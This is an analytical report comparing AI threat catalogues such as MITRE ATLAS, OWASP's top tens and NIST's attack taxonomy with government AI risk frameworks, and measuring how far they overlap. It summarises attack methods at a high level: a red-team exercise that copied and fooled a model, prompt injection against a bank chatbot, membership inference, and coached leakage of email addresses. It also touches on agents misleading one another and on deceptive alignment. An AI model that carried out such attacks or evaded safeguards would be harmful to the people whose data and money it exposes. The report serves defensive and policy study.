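An exercise at Microsoft shows how the levels work together. In 2020 the company's own security testers attacked an internal model that allocated computing resources, according to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*. They sent the model enough queries to build a working copy, found inputs that the copy handled badly, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. In ATLAS's terms, the testers began with model access, moved to attack staging when they built and probed the copy, and finished with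 an attack on the live system. A defender can check whether anyone in their organisation would notice each step, and few organisations monitor for someone sending a model thousands of queries.

MITRE (2023) says in its fact sheet that ATLAS draws on both observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by security groups. CyberDefenders slightly overstates this when it describes the case studies as real attacks on real systems, since its own leading example was an exercise. Some of the attacks were certainly crimes, including one in which attackers fooled a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system and caused losses of more than $77 million.

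In September 2025, MITRE began labeling each technique by the strength of the evidence for it. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines "Feasible" techniques as those that have worked in a research or academic setting, "Demonstrated" techniques as those that have worked in a realistic test, and "Realized" techniques as those that attackers have used in real attacks.

The catalogue has grown quickly. It launched in June 2021 with 30 techniques and 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021). By September 2025 it had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. CyberDefenders counts about 101 techniques in the May 2026 release, or about 170 with sub-techniques, and 57 case studies. EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026) also lists 35 mitigations, MITRE's word for measures against an attack.

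Some of that growth reflects new attacks, especially on AI agents, which act on a user's behalf with little supervision, and some comes from more people looking for attacks. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit a project whose members include Microsoft, the security company CrowdStrike and several large banks with helping to add or develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. MITRE now issues a release every month. The same project has written code that lets an organisation test prompt injection on its own chatbot, so the bank in this example could check whether the fraudster's attack works before he tries it.

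Some ATLAS entries are very narrow. "Cost Harvesting", in which an attacker runs up the victim's computing bill, has three sub-techniques, including one for tricking an agent into pointless work such as summarising a text a thousand times. Under reconnaissance, MITRE has separate entries for attackers who read journals, preprints and technical blogs to learn how a company's AI works. MITRE also uses academic research as evidence for the attacks in ATLAS.

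### The OWASP top tens

OWASP, the community of software security practitioners, aims for a list short enough to remember. Volunteers propose and describe weaknesses, then vote to narrow them to ten. The order reflects the judgement of people who work with these systems, which has some value, but it doesn't measure how often attacks occur. Each entry explains the weakness, suggests ways to prevent it and describes a few scenarios in which an attacker might exploit it.

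Prompt injection comes first in the 2025 list for applications built on language models. The others are:

- sensitive information disclosure
- weak points in the supply chain
- poisoning of data and models
- improper handling of a model's output
- excessive agency, meaning that the system has more power to act than it needs
- leakage of the developer's hidden instructions
- weaknesses in the databases that models search for relevant text
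- misinformation
- unbounded consumption of computing resources

The OWASP list is slightly broader than a catalogue of attacks because it includes misinformation, which can occur without an attacker. The bank's invented fee waiver fits in this category.

The 2026 list for agents covers what can go wrong once a system can take action. An attacker might redirect an agent's goal, misuse its tools, use its access rights or plant false information in its memory. Agents can also mislead one another, pass failures from one to the next or exploit a user's trust. If the bank let its chatbot make payments, an injected instruction could move a customer's money as well as reveal her balance. The bank would then need both lists, because the agent list covers much of what can happen after the instruction gets in, while the other list covers the weakness that lets it in.

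### NIST's attacks by goal, access and stage

Vassilev and colleagues, in the attack taxonomy that NIST publishes, classify attacks by several properties at once. They first separate attacks on predictive AI, such as credit-scoring software, from attacks on generative AI. They then distinguish attacks made while a model is being trained from those made after it is in use. They also group attacks under four headings according to the attacker's goal. Prompt injection appears under all four, and the last, misuse, applies only to generative AI.

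The last properties are the attacker's access and knowledge. Poisoning requires some control over the training data or the model. Direct prompt injection requires only the ability to send a message, while indirect injection requires control over something the model will read. An attacker may know everything about a model's workings or see only its answers. The bank can use these properties to shorten the list. If nobody outside the bank can alter its training data, it can spend less time on poisoning by customers and more on the suppliers who provided the data.

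### One attack in several lists

Membership inference, the attack that reveals whether a person's record was in a model's training data, is a useful test of these lists because it is well understood and easy to overlook. Hogan Lovells' *Model inversion and membership inference* explains that a model tends to be more confident about people whose records it was trained on. An attacker who already has some details about a person can submit them and check how confident the model is. To learn what level of confidence suggests a match, the attacker may first train a "shadow model" on known data and compare its answers on records from that data with its answers on other records. In an example from the UK's data protection regulator, attackers use a model trained on hospital records to work out whether someone had visited that hospital.

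ATLAS lists membership inference under the tactic of exfiltration (theft of data), within a technique for extracting private information through a model's normal question-and-answer interface. MITRE describes the shadow-model method in a sentence, warns that the attack can leak personal information or protected intellectual property, and applies the entry to predictive, generative and agentic AI. It rates the attack "Feasible", so the evidence comes from research. The broader technique is rated "Realized", but only one of its three sub-techniques, the copying of whole models, shares that rating. Someone who read only the broader technique's rating could easily conclude that criminals are already using membership inference against companies.

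Vassilev and colleagues classify the same attack under privacy and note that the attacker needs only the ability to query the model. They also discuss differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise during training to limit mathematically what an attacker can learn about any one person. OWASP has no separate entry for the attack, and its closest category is sensitive information disclosure. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, has a page for the attack called *Infer Training Data Membership*, but the page does not yet link to particular defences.

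The lists differ on who is harmed. IBM's *Membership inference attack* explains the concern mainly in terms of competitors, who might discover what data a company used and then copy or tamper with its model. That explanation doesn't mention the hospital patient. Both worries are legitimate, but a company that read only IBM's explanation might protect its trade secrets and give little thought to the people in its data.

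The Repository lists membership inference more than once, under different categories. On PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes the Repository's data, the page *Membership inference attack* shows IBM's entry under attacks on AI systems. The page *Adversarial AI* shows another author's entry, which uses membership inference against medical records as its example, under leaks of sensitive information. Each choice is defensible, but a person who counts privacy risks in the database will include one of these entries and miss the other.

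If the bank gathered all these entries, it would know how the attack works, what access the attacker needs and at least one defence. It would not know whether it had a legal duty to prevent or report the attack, because none of the entries covers the law. The entries also don't estimate how often anyone attempts the attack against a bank, or what a successful attempt would cost. MITRE's evidence ratings are the closest they come to a likelihood, but these only record whether a technique has ever worked and in what setting. The bank would probably also have to gather the entries by hand. MITRE publishes ATLAS as a structured data file, but Golpayegani and colleagues found that most AI risk taxonomies exist only as text in research papers.

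Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, make a related complaint that almost all AI risk taxonomies name risks without showing how to test for them. Their company, Eticas, audits AI systems, so it has an interest in this view, but they provide a worked example. They took published test results on whether an early version of GPT-4 would reveal an email address that someone had put into the conversation. It never did when the tester asked without first giving an example. After one demonstration of a model revealing such an address, it did so in 51% of trials, and after three demonstrations, in 84%. Eticas converts these rates to severity scores from 0 to 5 and bases the grade on the worst one, reasoning that an average would hide how quickly the protection failed.

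The thresholds depend on how the leak happens. A model gets the worst score if it reveals personal data from its training at a rate of 30%, but the threshold is 60% for repeating something from the conversation. Galdon Clavell and colleagues justify the higher threshold by arguing that people who typed in the information had at least some idea that they were exposing it. The researchers call the thresholds a first attempt, and they keep most of the equivalent figures for their other 69 subcategories private.

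This is more than the other lists offer, and an auditor could repeat it. But 84% is how often the model failed after a tester had coached it three times, not the chance that a customer's address will leak next year. The bank would still have to estimate how many fraudsters will try, how many will succeed, and what each success will cost.

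## Why did the two develop separately?

NIST expects a bank to estimate how likely an attack on its chatbot is, but the specialists who catalogue such attacks rarely try to. Officials and researchers were studying the same technology in the same years, so the poor fit between their documents is a little surprising.

Five explanations are plausible. Several could be true at once, and the evidence for some is much better than for others. First, laws need wording that outlasts any one technique. Second, researchers get credit for new lists of threats, while officials have to negotiate text that many parties can accept. Third, security, ethics and safety researchers work in separate disciplines. Fourth, much national risk work is secret. Fifth, nobody has the job of translating between the two kinds of document.

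### Who published what, and when

| Year | Frameworks, laws and standards | Threat taxonomies |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2018 | | Yampolskiy's pathways; Brundage and colleagues on malicious use |
| 2021 | European Commission proposes the AI Act | MITRE launches ATLAS; Weidinger and colleagues' first list |
| 2022 | | Weidinger and colleagues' second list |
| 2023 | NIST's framework; ISO/IEC 42001 | OWASP's first top ten for language models |
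| 2024 | EU AI Act; NIST's Generative AI Profile; China's first framework | An earlier edition of NIST's attack catalogue; work begins on the AI Risk Repository |
| 2025 | EU Code of Practice; China's version 2.0 | Vassilev and colleagues; Huwyler |
| 2026 | First amendments to the EU AI Act | Slattery and colleagues; Galdon Clavell and colleagues |

Researchers published first, though the gap is smaller than it looks in the table, because a law takes years to write. The Profile took only about nine months, from President Biden's order in October 2023 to NIST's approval in July 2024. By then NIST's staff had several taxonomies to draw on, so a lack of material can't explain why the Profile differs so much from them.

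### What officials cite

Whether officials cite researchers is one test of how separate the two groups were. The reference list in NIST's Profile has just over a hundred entries, and at least six are academic works that contain a taxonomy. Three are by Weidinger and colleagues. The others are by Shelby and colleagues on the harms of algorithmic systems, Lee and colleagues on privacy, and Katzman and colleagues on harms of representation, such as stereotyping. Ten more entries are NIST's own publications, including its attack catalogue.

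The practitioners' catalogues are even less well represented in the Profile's reference list, which omits both ATLAS and OWASP's top ten, although NIST links to the OWASP list in a passage on reporting incidents. An engineer at the bank who followed up the references would find a good deal about stereotyping and privacy but would have to learn about ATLAS elsewhere.

NIST also seems to have used the academic taxonomies mainly as evidence about particular risks. For example, it links to Lee and colleagues' taxonomy where it introduces privacy, but keeps privacy as a single category. It credits only one outside classification for its suggested groups, from the interim International AI Safety Report, which researchers wrote for governments.

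The EU and Chinese documents are harder to judge by their citations. Each of the opening commitments in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) cites articles and recitals of the AI Act as its legal basis. The Code then suggests that developers review the research literature themselves. China's official announcement of Framework 2.0, which Geopolitechs reproduces in English, says that research institutes helped write the framework but doesn't name them or the research they used.

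A broader count suggests that AI policy documents often cite little technical research. *MAIR* (2021) checked 196 policy documents for citations to 164,105 AI papers from one large preprint server. Only 37 of the documents cited any of those papers, and together they cited 146 of them. But the study is older than nearly every framework in the table, and its method would miss research that appeared only in journals or books.

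Citations are an imperfect measure of influence. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) examines Overton, a very large index of policy documents that uses text mining to find their references. It notes that these references show what the document's writer paid attention to, and that the writer may not be the policymaker. Officials can also borrow an idea without citing it, or cite a paper that had no effect on their decision. The citation count for NIST's Profile is therefore good evidence that its writers knew of the academic taxonomies, but weaker evidence of how much they relied on them.

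### Wording that has to last

MITRE updates ATLAS every month, whereas the first amendments to the EU AI Act took effect about two years after the Act did. A law that named every attack would soon be outdated, so it makes sense for legislators to name the harm or the duty and leave the technique open. For the same reason, companies that sign the EU Code agree to interpret its commitments by their purpose, so that the text remains "effective, relevant, and future-proof".

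Legal categories must also hold up against companies that would prefer to be classified differently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review led from the University of Oxford, warns that companies may try to game thresholds and definitions to reduce their duties. MITRE doesn't have this problem because nobody pays a fine for matching an entry in ATLAS. It can therefore write narrow entries that would be easy to evade if they were legal definitions.

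Still, governments can name attack techniques, as the EU did in its rules for high-risk systems. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) names data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. That code is voluntary, and the government intended it as the basis for an international standard, so it could be specific without binding anyone to a list that might go out of date.

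The EU kept the Act broad and put much of the detail in the Code's appendices. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker calls the appendices some of the best available taxonomies of models' dangerous capabilities, propensities and affordances. These terms mean, roughly, what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what its surroundings allow it to do, such as using a bank's payment system. That is one speaker's opinion, but it suggests that official texts don't have to be vague.

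The need for lasting wording is a good explanation for the breadth of the AI Act but a poor one for NIST's framework, which is voluntary and which NIST can revise without a vote in Congress. It also fits China's framework poorly, since the country's standards committee published a second version after only a year.

### New lists and negotiated texts

Officials usually need other people's agreement. The chairs who drafted the EU Code first planned to include key performance indicators, which are measurable signs that a company is keeping a commitment. They dropped these indicators in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), told participants not to expect them in the final version, and tightened the reporting commitments instead. They also had little time. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the Commission released the Code about three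 weeks before the duties it helps companies meet took effect.

People disagreed about the categories too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argued in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the first draft, that the draft's list of systemic risks would draw effort away from risks with stronger recent evidence. It asked the chairs to reconsider their whole approach. The chairs had to settle on one list, so they couldn't satisfy both Hugging Face and everyone else.

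A researcher who dislikes the existing taxonomies can publish another. Slattery and colleagues found that few of the taxonomies they collected explain how to revise them, which makes researchers more likely to write a new one than update an old one. Even researchers trying to organise the field have added taxonomies. Slattery and colleagues wrote two to organise the ones they had collected, and Huwyler proposed another because he found the existing catalogues disconnected from one another.

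This is what one would expect if academic careers reward new lists, but it isn't direct evidence that they do. Some of these researchers wrote new lists because the old ones had gaps. Huwyler comes closer to direct evidence when he argues that academics prefer novel attacks to everyday failures. He classified 133 AI incidents from 2025 and put 61% under misuse and 27% under unreliable outputs, such as the bank's invented fee waiver. But the comparison is suggestive at best, because his misuse category includes prompt injection and jailbreaking (wording a request to get around a model's safeguards), which security researchers study a great deal, and he doesn't report how many of the 47 sources in his literature review concentrate on attacks.

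A negotiated document can still be specific. OWASP's volunteers produce specific entries for their top ten by voting, and MITRE develops ATLAS with banks and technology companies. The difference from the EU Code may be that these contributors want to use the list themselves, whereas some of the companies that commented on the Code would have to obey it.

### Separate disciplines

The best measurements of separation concern researchers, not governments. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety covered topics such as keeping powerful systems under control, and ethics covered topics such as fairness and accountability. They then mapped who had written papers together and found that 83% of collaborations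 were between people in the same group.

The split has been attributed partly to two complaints. Some ethics researchers think that work on unlikely catastrophes takes money and attention from people whom AI is already harming. Some engineers think that calls for justice or inclusion are too imprecise to build into a system. These groups would plausibly write different taxonomies, since they disagree about which harms deserve the effort.

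The headline figure may overstate the divide. Roytburg and Miller limited this analysis to the 4,564 authors with at least two relevant papers, and 51% of them had used keywords from both fields. They also emphasise that a few well-connected people link the two groups, with the top 1% lying on 58% of the shortest paths between them. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the top 1% still lay on 53% of those paths. Most of the dependence on a few people therefore comes from the general shape of the network and would exist without any quarrel between safety and ethics.

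A better sign of distance is that only 17% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, compared with 22% in the shuffled network. The gap is real but not huge. The study also can't show whether security researchers form a separate group, because it treats AI security as related to safety.

A split among researchers doesn't by itself explain a split between researchers and governments. It could if officials listened to only one group, and Roytburg and Miller argue that international safety reports neglect bias while UNESCO's ethics guidance neglects catastrophes. But NIST's Profile is a counterexample, since it covers both bias and weapons.

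Governments have similar divisions. The UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* covers security risks to AI systems and leaves safety and AI-assisted hacking to other parts of government. If a fraudster attacked the bank's chatbot and then used another AI system to write scam messages with what he stole, different officials would be responsible for the two parts of the crime. A researcher with one taxonomy covering all these risks might not know where in government to send it.

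The groups' different intellectual histories probably matter more than who works with whom. Huwyler traces the attack catalogues to early research on fooling and poisoning classifiers, models that sort things into categories. That work led to ATLAS. The official frameworks draw more on general risk management, which has long been applied to factories, aircraft and medical devices. Risk managers want to know how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, whereas security researchers want to know whether an attack works.

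Even definitions of "AI" have differed. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019) compares AI researchers' definitions with those in 39 policy documents that governments, companies and other organisations published between 2017 and 2019. The researchers tended to define AI by how well a system reasons or acts towards a goal, while the policy documents tended to compare it with humans. Someone who defines AI by comparing it with humans might overlook the bank's credit-scoring software because it doesn't resemble a person.

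Ziosi and 28 colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the traditions fit together badly. They listed unsolved problems at each stage of managing risk from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. They sorted these by whether scientists lack a consensus, whether current AI practice fits poorly with established risk management, or whether people agree on what to do but don't do it well.

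The usual ways of deciding how much risk to accept fit frontier AI poorly. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Frontier AI developers more often set a capability threshold, such as a level of hacking skill, and add protections once a model reaches it. A risk manager can learn something from that threshold about what the model could do, but not how often it will do harm. Many of the main AI standards also fit these systems poorly because they were written for narrower ones.

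The chapters on planning and on identifying risks, where a taxonomy should be most useful, contain fifteen open problems. Ziosi and colleagues attribute eight to poor fit, six to poor implementation and only one, how to judge protections with little history of real use, to a lack of consensus. One of the implementation problems is that most organisations still don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, even though plenty of taxonomies could help them.

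These counts call for caution because the paper describes its list as illustrative, and a well-studied area may have more entries simply because its problems are easier to see. The paper also focuses on safety risks from frontier AI, so the results might differ for fairness or for a bank's older software. Still, if the proportions are roughly right, agreement among scientists would solve less of the problem than one might hope.

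### Secrecy

The UK keeps its full national risk assessment secret, so outside researchers can't check how officials scored an AI-assisted attack on a bank or suggest a better estimate. Officials may also know of attacks that never appear in a public catalogue. Secrecy would be a strong explanation for the split if the documents in question were mostly national risk assessments.

Secrecy probably keeps researchers out of national emergency planning, but it explains little elsewhere, because most government frameworks are public. Anyone can read NIST's framework, the AI Act, the EU Code and China's framework, and these also fit the detailed taxonomies poorly. The UK has also published scenarios of how AI might develop, which, according to Ziosi and colleagues, range from gradual adoption to worldwide catastrophe.

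Commercial confidentiality may be the bigger obstacle. Signatories to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework, but they need not publish that version. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often publish too little detail about their safety tests. Academics who write taxonomies may therefore have to guess how a company ranks its risks, even when a regulator knows.

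### Nobody's job

Officials have known for some time that vocabulary is a problem. Slattery and colleagues note that the EU–US Trade and Technology Council, a forum for officials from both sides, said in a joint roadmap that "shared terminologies and taxonomies are essential" if their approaches to AI risk are to work together. But the council was trying to align two governments with each other, which helps a bank with customers in Frankfurt and New York but doesn't connect either government's terms to an entry in ATLAS.

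NIST is the most obvious candidate to translate between government frameworks and academic taxonomies, since it publishes a risk framework, an attack catalogue and a glossary. It has done some of this by citing the catalogue in the Profile. But the two documents still classify prompt injection differently, so publishing both through one agency evidently wasn't enough to make their categories match.

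The EU leaves much of the task to companies. Under the Code, each developer compiles its own list of possible systemic risks, in addition to the four that everyone must assess. It must consider incident reports and relevant information from the AI Office, from an official panel of independent scientists, and from bodies such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Research can therefore inform these lists, but several companies may each translate the same research into risks and arrive at different answers.

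The International AI Safety Report comes closest to a dedicated link between academic research and government policy. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' web page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025, updated June 2026) explains that independent experts wrote the report to inform policymakers. The report groups AI's harms into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. NIST borrowed essentially the same three groups from the interim edition in 2024, so at least one classification has already passed from researchers into a government document through the report. But the report makes no specific policy recommendations, and a bank's compliance officer would still have to work out which duties apply to which risk.

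Much of the translation depends on individuals. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, was also one of the three chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter with six vice-chairs, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). Daniel Privitera, a vice-chair, co-wrote the first full edition of the report. Marta Ziosi, another vice-chair, went on to lead the Oxford review, and her co-authors included Peter Slattery and Stephen Casper from the AI Risk Repository. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) gives Bengio special credit for connecting research with policy. The paper proposes that NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, should lead the effort to establish what scientists agree on, which suggests that its author didn't think anyone was doing that adequately.

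Ziosi and colleagues' review gives the same impression. For nearly every open problem, they name several groups that should work on it. They assign the problem of designing classifications that companies can't easily game to standards developers, the bodies that check compliance, and intergovernmental organisations. All of these groups could contribute, but none would clearly be at fault if the work didn't get done. Ziosi and colleagues warn that without a shared agenda, the many current efforts may duplicate or contradict one another.

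It is difficult to prove that a missing institution caused anything, since agencies might have created one and still disagreed about categories. The lack of a translator can explain why the differences between the documents lasted after people noticed them, but not why the documents differed in the first place.

### How far "in parallel" is accurate

Officials and researchers published most of these documents separately, for different readers, and mostly kept their own categories, but they had some contact. NIST's staff cited academic taxonomies, Chinese research institutes helped with Framework 2.0, and academics led the drafting of the EU Code. Such contact does not always bring much influence. Geopolitechs reports that much of China's academic debate about AI governance seems to have had little effect on policy.

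The evidence best supports the explanation that risk managers and attack researchers came from different traditions and began with different questions, and that nobody later had the job of connecting their answers. Negotiation also mattered, at least in Europe, where the drafting of the Code left a record of what the chairs gave up. The need for wording that lasts matters for binding law, and secrecy matters for national risk assessments, but neither explains much elsewhere. It is plausible that academic careers reward new lists, though the evidence is mostly that so many lists exist.

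## How large is the mismatch when it is measured?

On average, a US federal document about AI mentions about four of the 24 kinds of risk in the AI Risk Repository and deals with only one in any detail. These averages come from counts in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). The documents in the Repository, most of them by academics or companies, cover eight on average.

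Official documents seem to cover less, but the comparison is a little unfair to them. Slattery and colleagues left out any list that dealt with only one category of risk, but the federal collection includes a section of a flood-forecasting act that discusses AI as a possible research priority for a National Weather Service fellowship. That section has no reason to cover job losses or biological weapons.

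### Government documents against 24 risks

The federal counts come from a larger project by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the Repository, and CSET, the Georgetown research centre. CSET's AGORA archive holds laws, regulations, standards and similar documents that deal directly with AI. Checking each one for 24 kinds of risk would take people a very long time, so the researchers looked for a language model that could do it.

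In the pilot, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025), five models and six human reviewers classified the same six documents. The researchers then had the best-performing model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, classify more than 950 documents. CSET lists governance failure, attacks on AI systems and lack of transparency as the most covered risks in the pilot. The least covered were AI welfare, risks from many AI systems interacting, and the devaluation of human work.

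CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that the April 2026 update covered more than 1,000 documents. According to a newsletter summary, learnbydoingwithsteven's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the researchers also replaced a five-point scale with a more reliable three-point one and rewrote the model's instructions to make it less overconfident. A document now scores one if it never mentions a risk, two if it mentions the risk in a few sentences without describing specific measures, and three if it sets out measures with clear procedures, usually in a paragraph or more.

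In the update, the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the five most covered risks were attacks on AI systems, governance failure, unreliability, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The five least covered were AI welfare, interacting AI systems, devalued human work, concentrated power and environmental harm. Hung and colleagues looked more closely at 684 federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The table gives their figures for the six most mentioned risks and some of the least mentioned.

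| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of the 684 | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses in AI systems and attacks on them | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| Governance failure | 267 | 39% | 107 |
| Unreliability | 261 | 38% | 71 |
| Competitive races | 251 | 37% | 41 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 24% | 72 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 6% | 2 |
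| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 7 |
| Concentrated power | 21 | 3% | 1 |
| Devalued human work | 16 | 2% | 0 |
| Interacting AI systems | 9 | 1% | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The last column matters more to anyone who has to act on these documents. Almost half of them mention attacks on AI systems, but fewer than a quarter of those set out any measures in detail. That share did not reach half for any risk. Hung and colleagues describe documents that call for a plan to manage security weaknesses but give no criteria for judging the plan. The bank's engineer presumably already knows that security is important, so she would learn little from such a document.

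The figure for governance failure is probably too high. Under the project's rules, a document covers this risk only if it explains how rules or oversight might fail. A law that merely sets up an oversight board shouldn't count, but the model often counted such laws. A note on the project's dashboard, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, warned that the model applied the label too unreliably for anyone to conclude that governance failure was among the most covered risks. The April results still ranked it second, with a warning that the model tends to find coverage wherever a document mentions governance. A similar mistake might inflate the figure for competitive races, since a document can call for American leadership in AI without discussing the danger that a race will lead developers to release unsafe systems.

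The collection is also mostly American, so it provides little evidence about Europe or China. Hung and colleagues count each document once, whether it is a major executive order or one section of an act. According to the newsletter summary, 44% of the "hard law" documents are in force, 43% are defunct and 12% are still proposals. The counts therefore measure what officials and legislators have written about AI, much of which a bank doesn't have to follow today.

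The MIT AI Risk Initiative calls the results indicative and is still working on a systematic validation study. More human reviewers would help, but they wouldn't agree on everything either. In *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, people and a language model labeled passages from company documents using the same list of 24 risks. The researchers measured agreement by dividing the number of labels two coders shared by the number that either of them used. If one coder marks a passage as both privacy and security and the other marks only privacy, they score 0.5. Average agreement ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 between two people and from 0.51 to 0.76 between a person and the model.

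If the model does about as well on laws, its results are good enough to show that federal documents pay far more attention to security than to environmental harm. But I would not read much into the difference between privacy and transparency.

The lowest rows in the table are also less of a mismatch than they look, because most researchers neglect these subjects just as officials do. Few of the Repository's own source documents cover AI welfare or interacting AI systems.

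### One person's scores for 21 documents

Covi Franklin's *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (2026), a post on an online forum, uses a smaller and more international sample. Franklin chose 21 prominent documents, including the EU AI Act, NIST's framework and the safety policies of several AI companies, and scored each on 29 kinds of risk. A document scored zero if it did not mention a risk, one if it only mentioned it, two if it contained specific provisions, and three if it backed those provisions with enforcement, such as audits or penalties. The average of the 609 scores was 0.64.

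Franklin also grouped the risks into eight domains, which gives 168 document-domain pairs. Of these, 58% scored zero, 30% scored one, 10% scored two and 2% scored three. In almost nine out of ten pairs, the document either ignored the domain or mentioned it without requiring or recommending anything specific.

Alignment and control, which means keeping AI systems to human aims and under human direction, had the highest average score, 1.04. Economic and systemic risks had the lowest, 0.30. Franklin suggests that the writers of these documents concentrate on risks they already have the tools to handle. An AI company that already tests its models can easily promise to test them, but no existing institution is set up to deal with mass job losses from AI. Anthropic's safety policy scored 2.3 on alignment and control, above the EU AI Act's 1.3. On economic risks it scored only 0.3, and Google DeepMind's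 policy scored zero.

Franklin picked the documents, chose the categories and gave all the scores, so the results depend on one person's judgement. Franklin published the scores with the supporting excerpts and reasoning, so readers can check them. But some problems would remain even if a second scorer agreed with every score.

The scale's top score requires enforcement, which makes it nearly impossible for a voluntary document to reach. NIST's voluntary framework would fall short even if it dealt perfectly with all 29 risks. Franklin also chose documents partly for their relevance to the most advanced AI, so their limited coverage of jobs and inequality isn't very surprising.

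Some of the 29 "risks" are controls. Franklin found that eleven categories scored close to zero across all the documents. They include "deceptive alignment monitoring" (checking whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims) and "crisis coordination mechanisms". A government could take the dangers these controls address seriously but prefer a different remedy.

The average can also be low when the documents together cover every domain. If eight laws each dealt thoroughly and enforceably with a different one of Franklin's eight domains and ignored the rest, they would together cover the whole list, yet 88% of the law-domain pairs would score zero and the average would be below 0.4. The 58% therefore shows that most of the documents are narrower than Franklin's list, not that 58% of risks lack rules. The eleven categories that nearly every document neglects are better evidence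 of a gap, at least where the category is a danger and not a remedy.

The same caution applies to the federal documents. In Hung and colleagues' data, 84% of the possible document-risk pairs are blank, but the collection contains hundreds of narrow documents that were not meant to cover the whole subject.

### The detailed lists against each other

The detailed lists from researchers and security specialists also fit one another imperfectly, even when they cover the same subject, so it isn't clear what governments are failing to match.

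Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026), in *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, compared the two best-known practitioners' lists by sorting 52 case studies from MITRE's ATLAS under the ten weaknesses in OWASP's list for language models. They found "substantial but uneven alignment". Some weaknesses on OWASP's list rarely came up in the ATLAS cases. Other gaps involved weaknesses specific to one type of data, such as text, images or sound, and OWASP's list did not capture the ways attackers prepare.

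Most of this probably follows from the two lists' different purposes. ATLAS has a tactic for preparation, such as building a copy of a model to practise on, which doesn't belong in OWASP's list of application weaknesses. OWASP's list for language models was also never meant to cover facial recognition systems, such as the one attackers fooled at a tax authority. OWASP does include misinformation, but this needs no attacker, so a catalogue of attacks would probably contain few examples of it.

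This is early-stage conference research, and its findings are a better guide to the types of gap than to their size. The 52 case studies are also only part of ATLAS. They cover attacks that somebody has written up, and ATLAS may well include a technique for a weakness that none of the cases illustrates.

The gaps are wider between lists with different subjects. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) studied what could go wrong when AI agents work in ordinary jobs. They gave a language model descriptions of 2,078 job tasks from a US government database, and it produced 8,356 risk scenarios. They added 233 recorded incidents and failures, then extended an existing taxonomy to cover them all, which resulted in 15 categories. They compared these categories with ten established classifications, including the Repository's, and recorded a full,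 partial or no match in each case.

Nine of the ten classifications fully covered discrimination, and seven fully covered physical harm. None fully covered "operational failures", in which an agent disrupts an organisation's work, and eight omitted them. None fully covered "strategic failures" either, and seven omitted them. Only two fully covered an agent's "erroneous actions", such as misreading data or giving bad advice, although this was the largest category in the scenarios.

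If the bank let an agent run its payments and the agent froze them for an afternoon, most of these lists would have no category for the disruption. The omission may be deliberate, because many of the lists are about harm to people and society, while a frozen payment system is mainly the bank's own problem. One of the ten covers only AI that generates speech.

La Malfa and colleagues judged the matches themselves, using their own categories as the standard, and almost any list will look incomplete beside one written for a different purpose. Their own list has no category for AI welfare, so it would presumably look incomplete beside the Repository. A model also generated most of their scenarios. Forty-five workers rated the plausibility of a sample at about 4 out of 5, but plausible failures can still be rare, and the researchers warn against treating the frequencies as estimates of real risk.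 They also wrongly describe the Repository as built specifically for AI agents.

In a smaller part of the study, twenty-six workers each classified five scenarios using three lists: the new one, the taxonomy it extended, and the Repository's seven domains with their subdomains. They could also answer that nothing fitted. The success rate was above 96% for all three lists, which suggests that workers could nearly always place a scenario. But with the Repository's list, 52% of the answers fell in a single domain, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations".

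The Repository had almost perfect coverage, but more than half of the problems fell into one category, which would make it less useful to a manager who wanted to know what kinds of problems to prepare for. One participant, a family doctor, found a category for a scenario about a wrong prescription but complained that the Repository emphasised the technical failure over the risk to patients.

### How the results fit together

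| Study | What it compares | Who judged | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mylius and colleagues, later extended by Hung and colleagues | Government documents, mostly American, with the Repository's 24 risks | A language model | Security gets the most attention; social, economic and emerging risks get little |
| Franklin | 21 prominent documents with 29 risks | One person | Average of 0.64 out of 3; 58% of document–domain pairs at zero |
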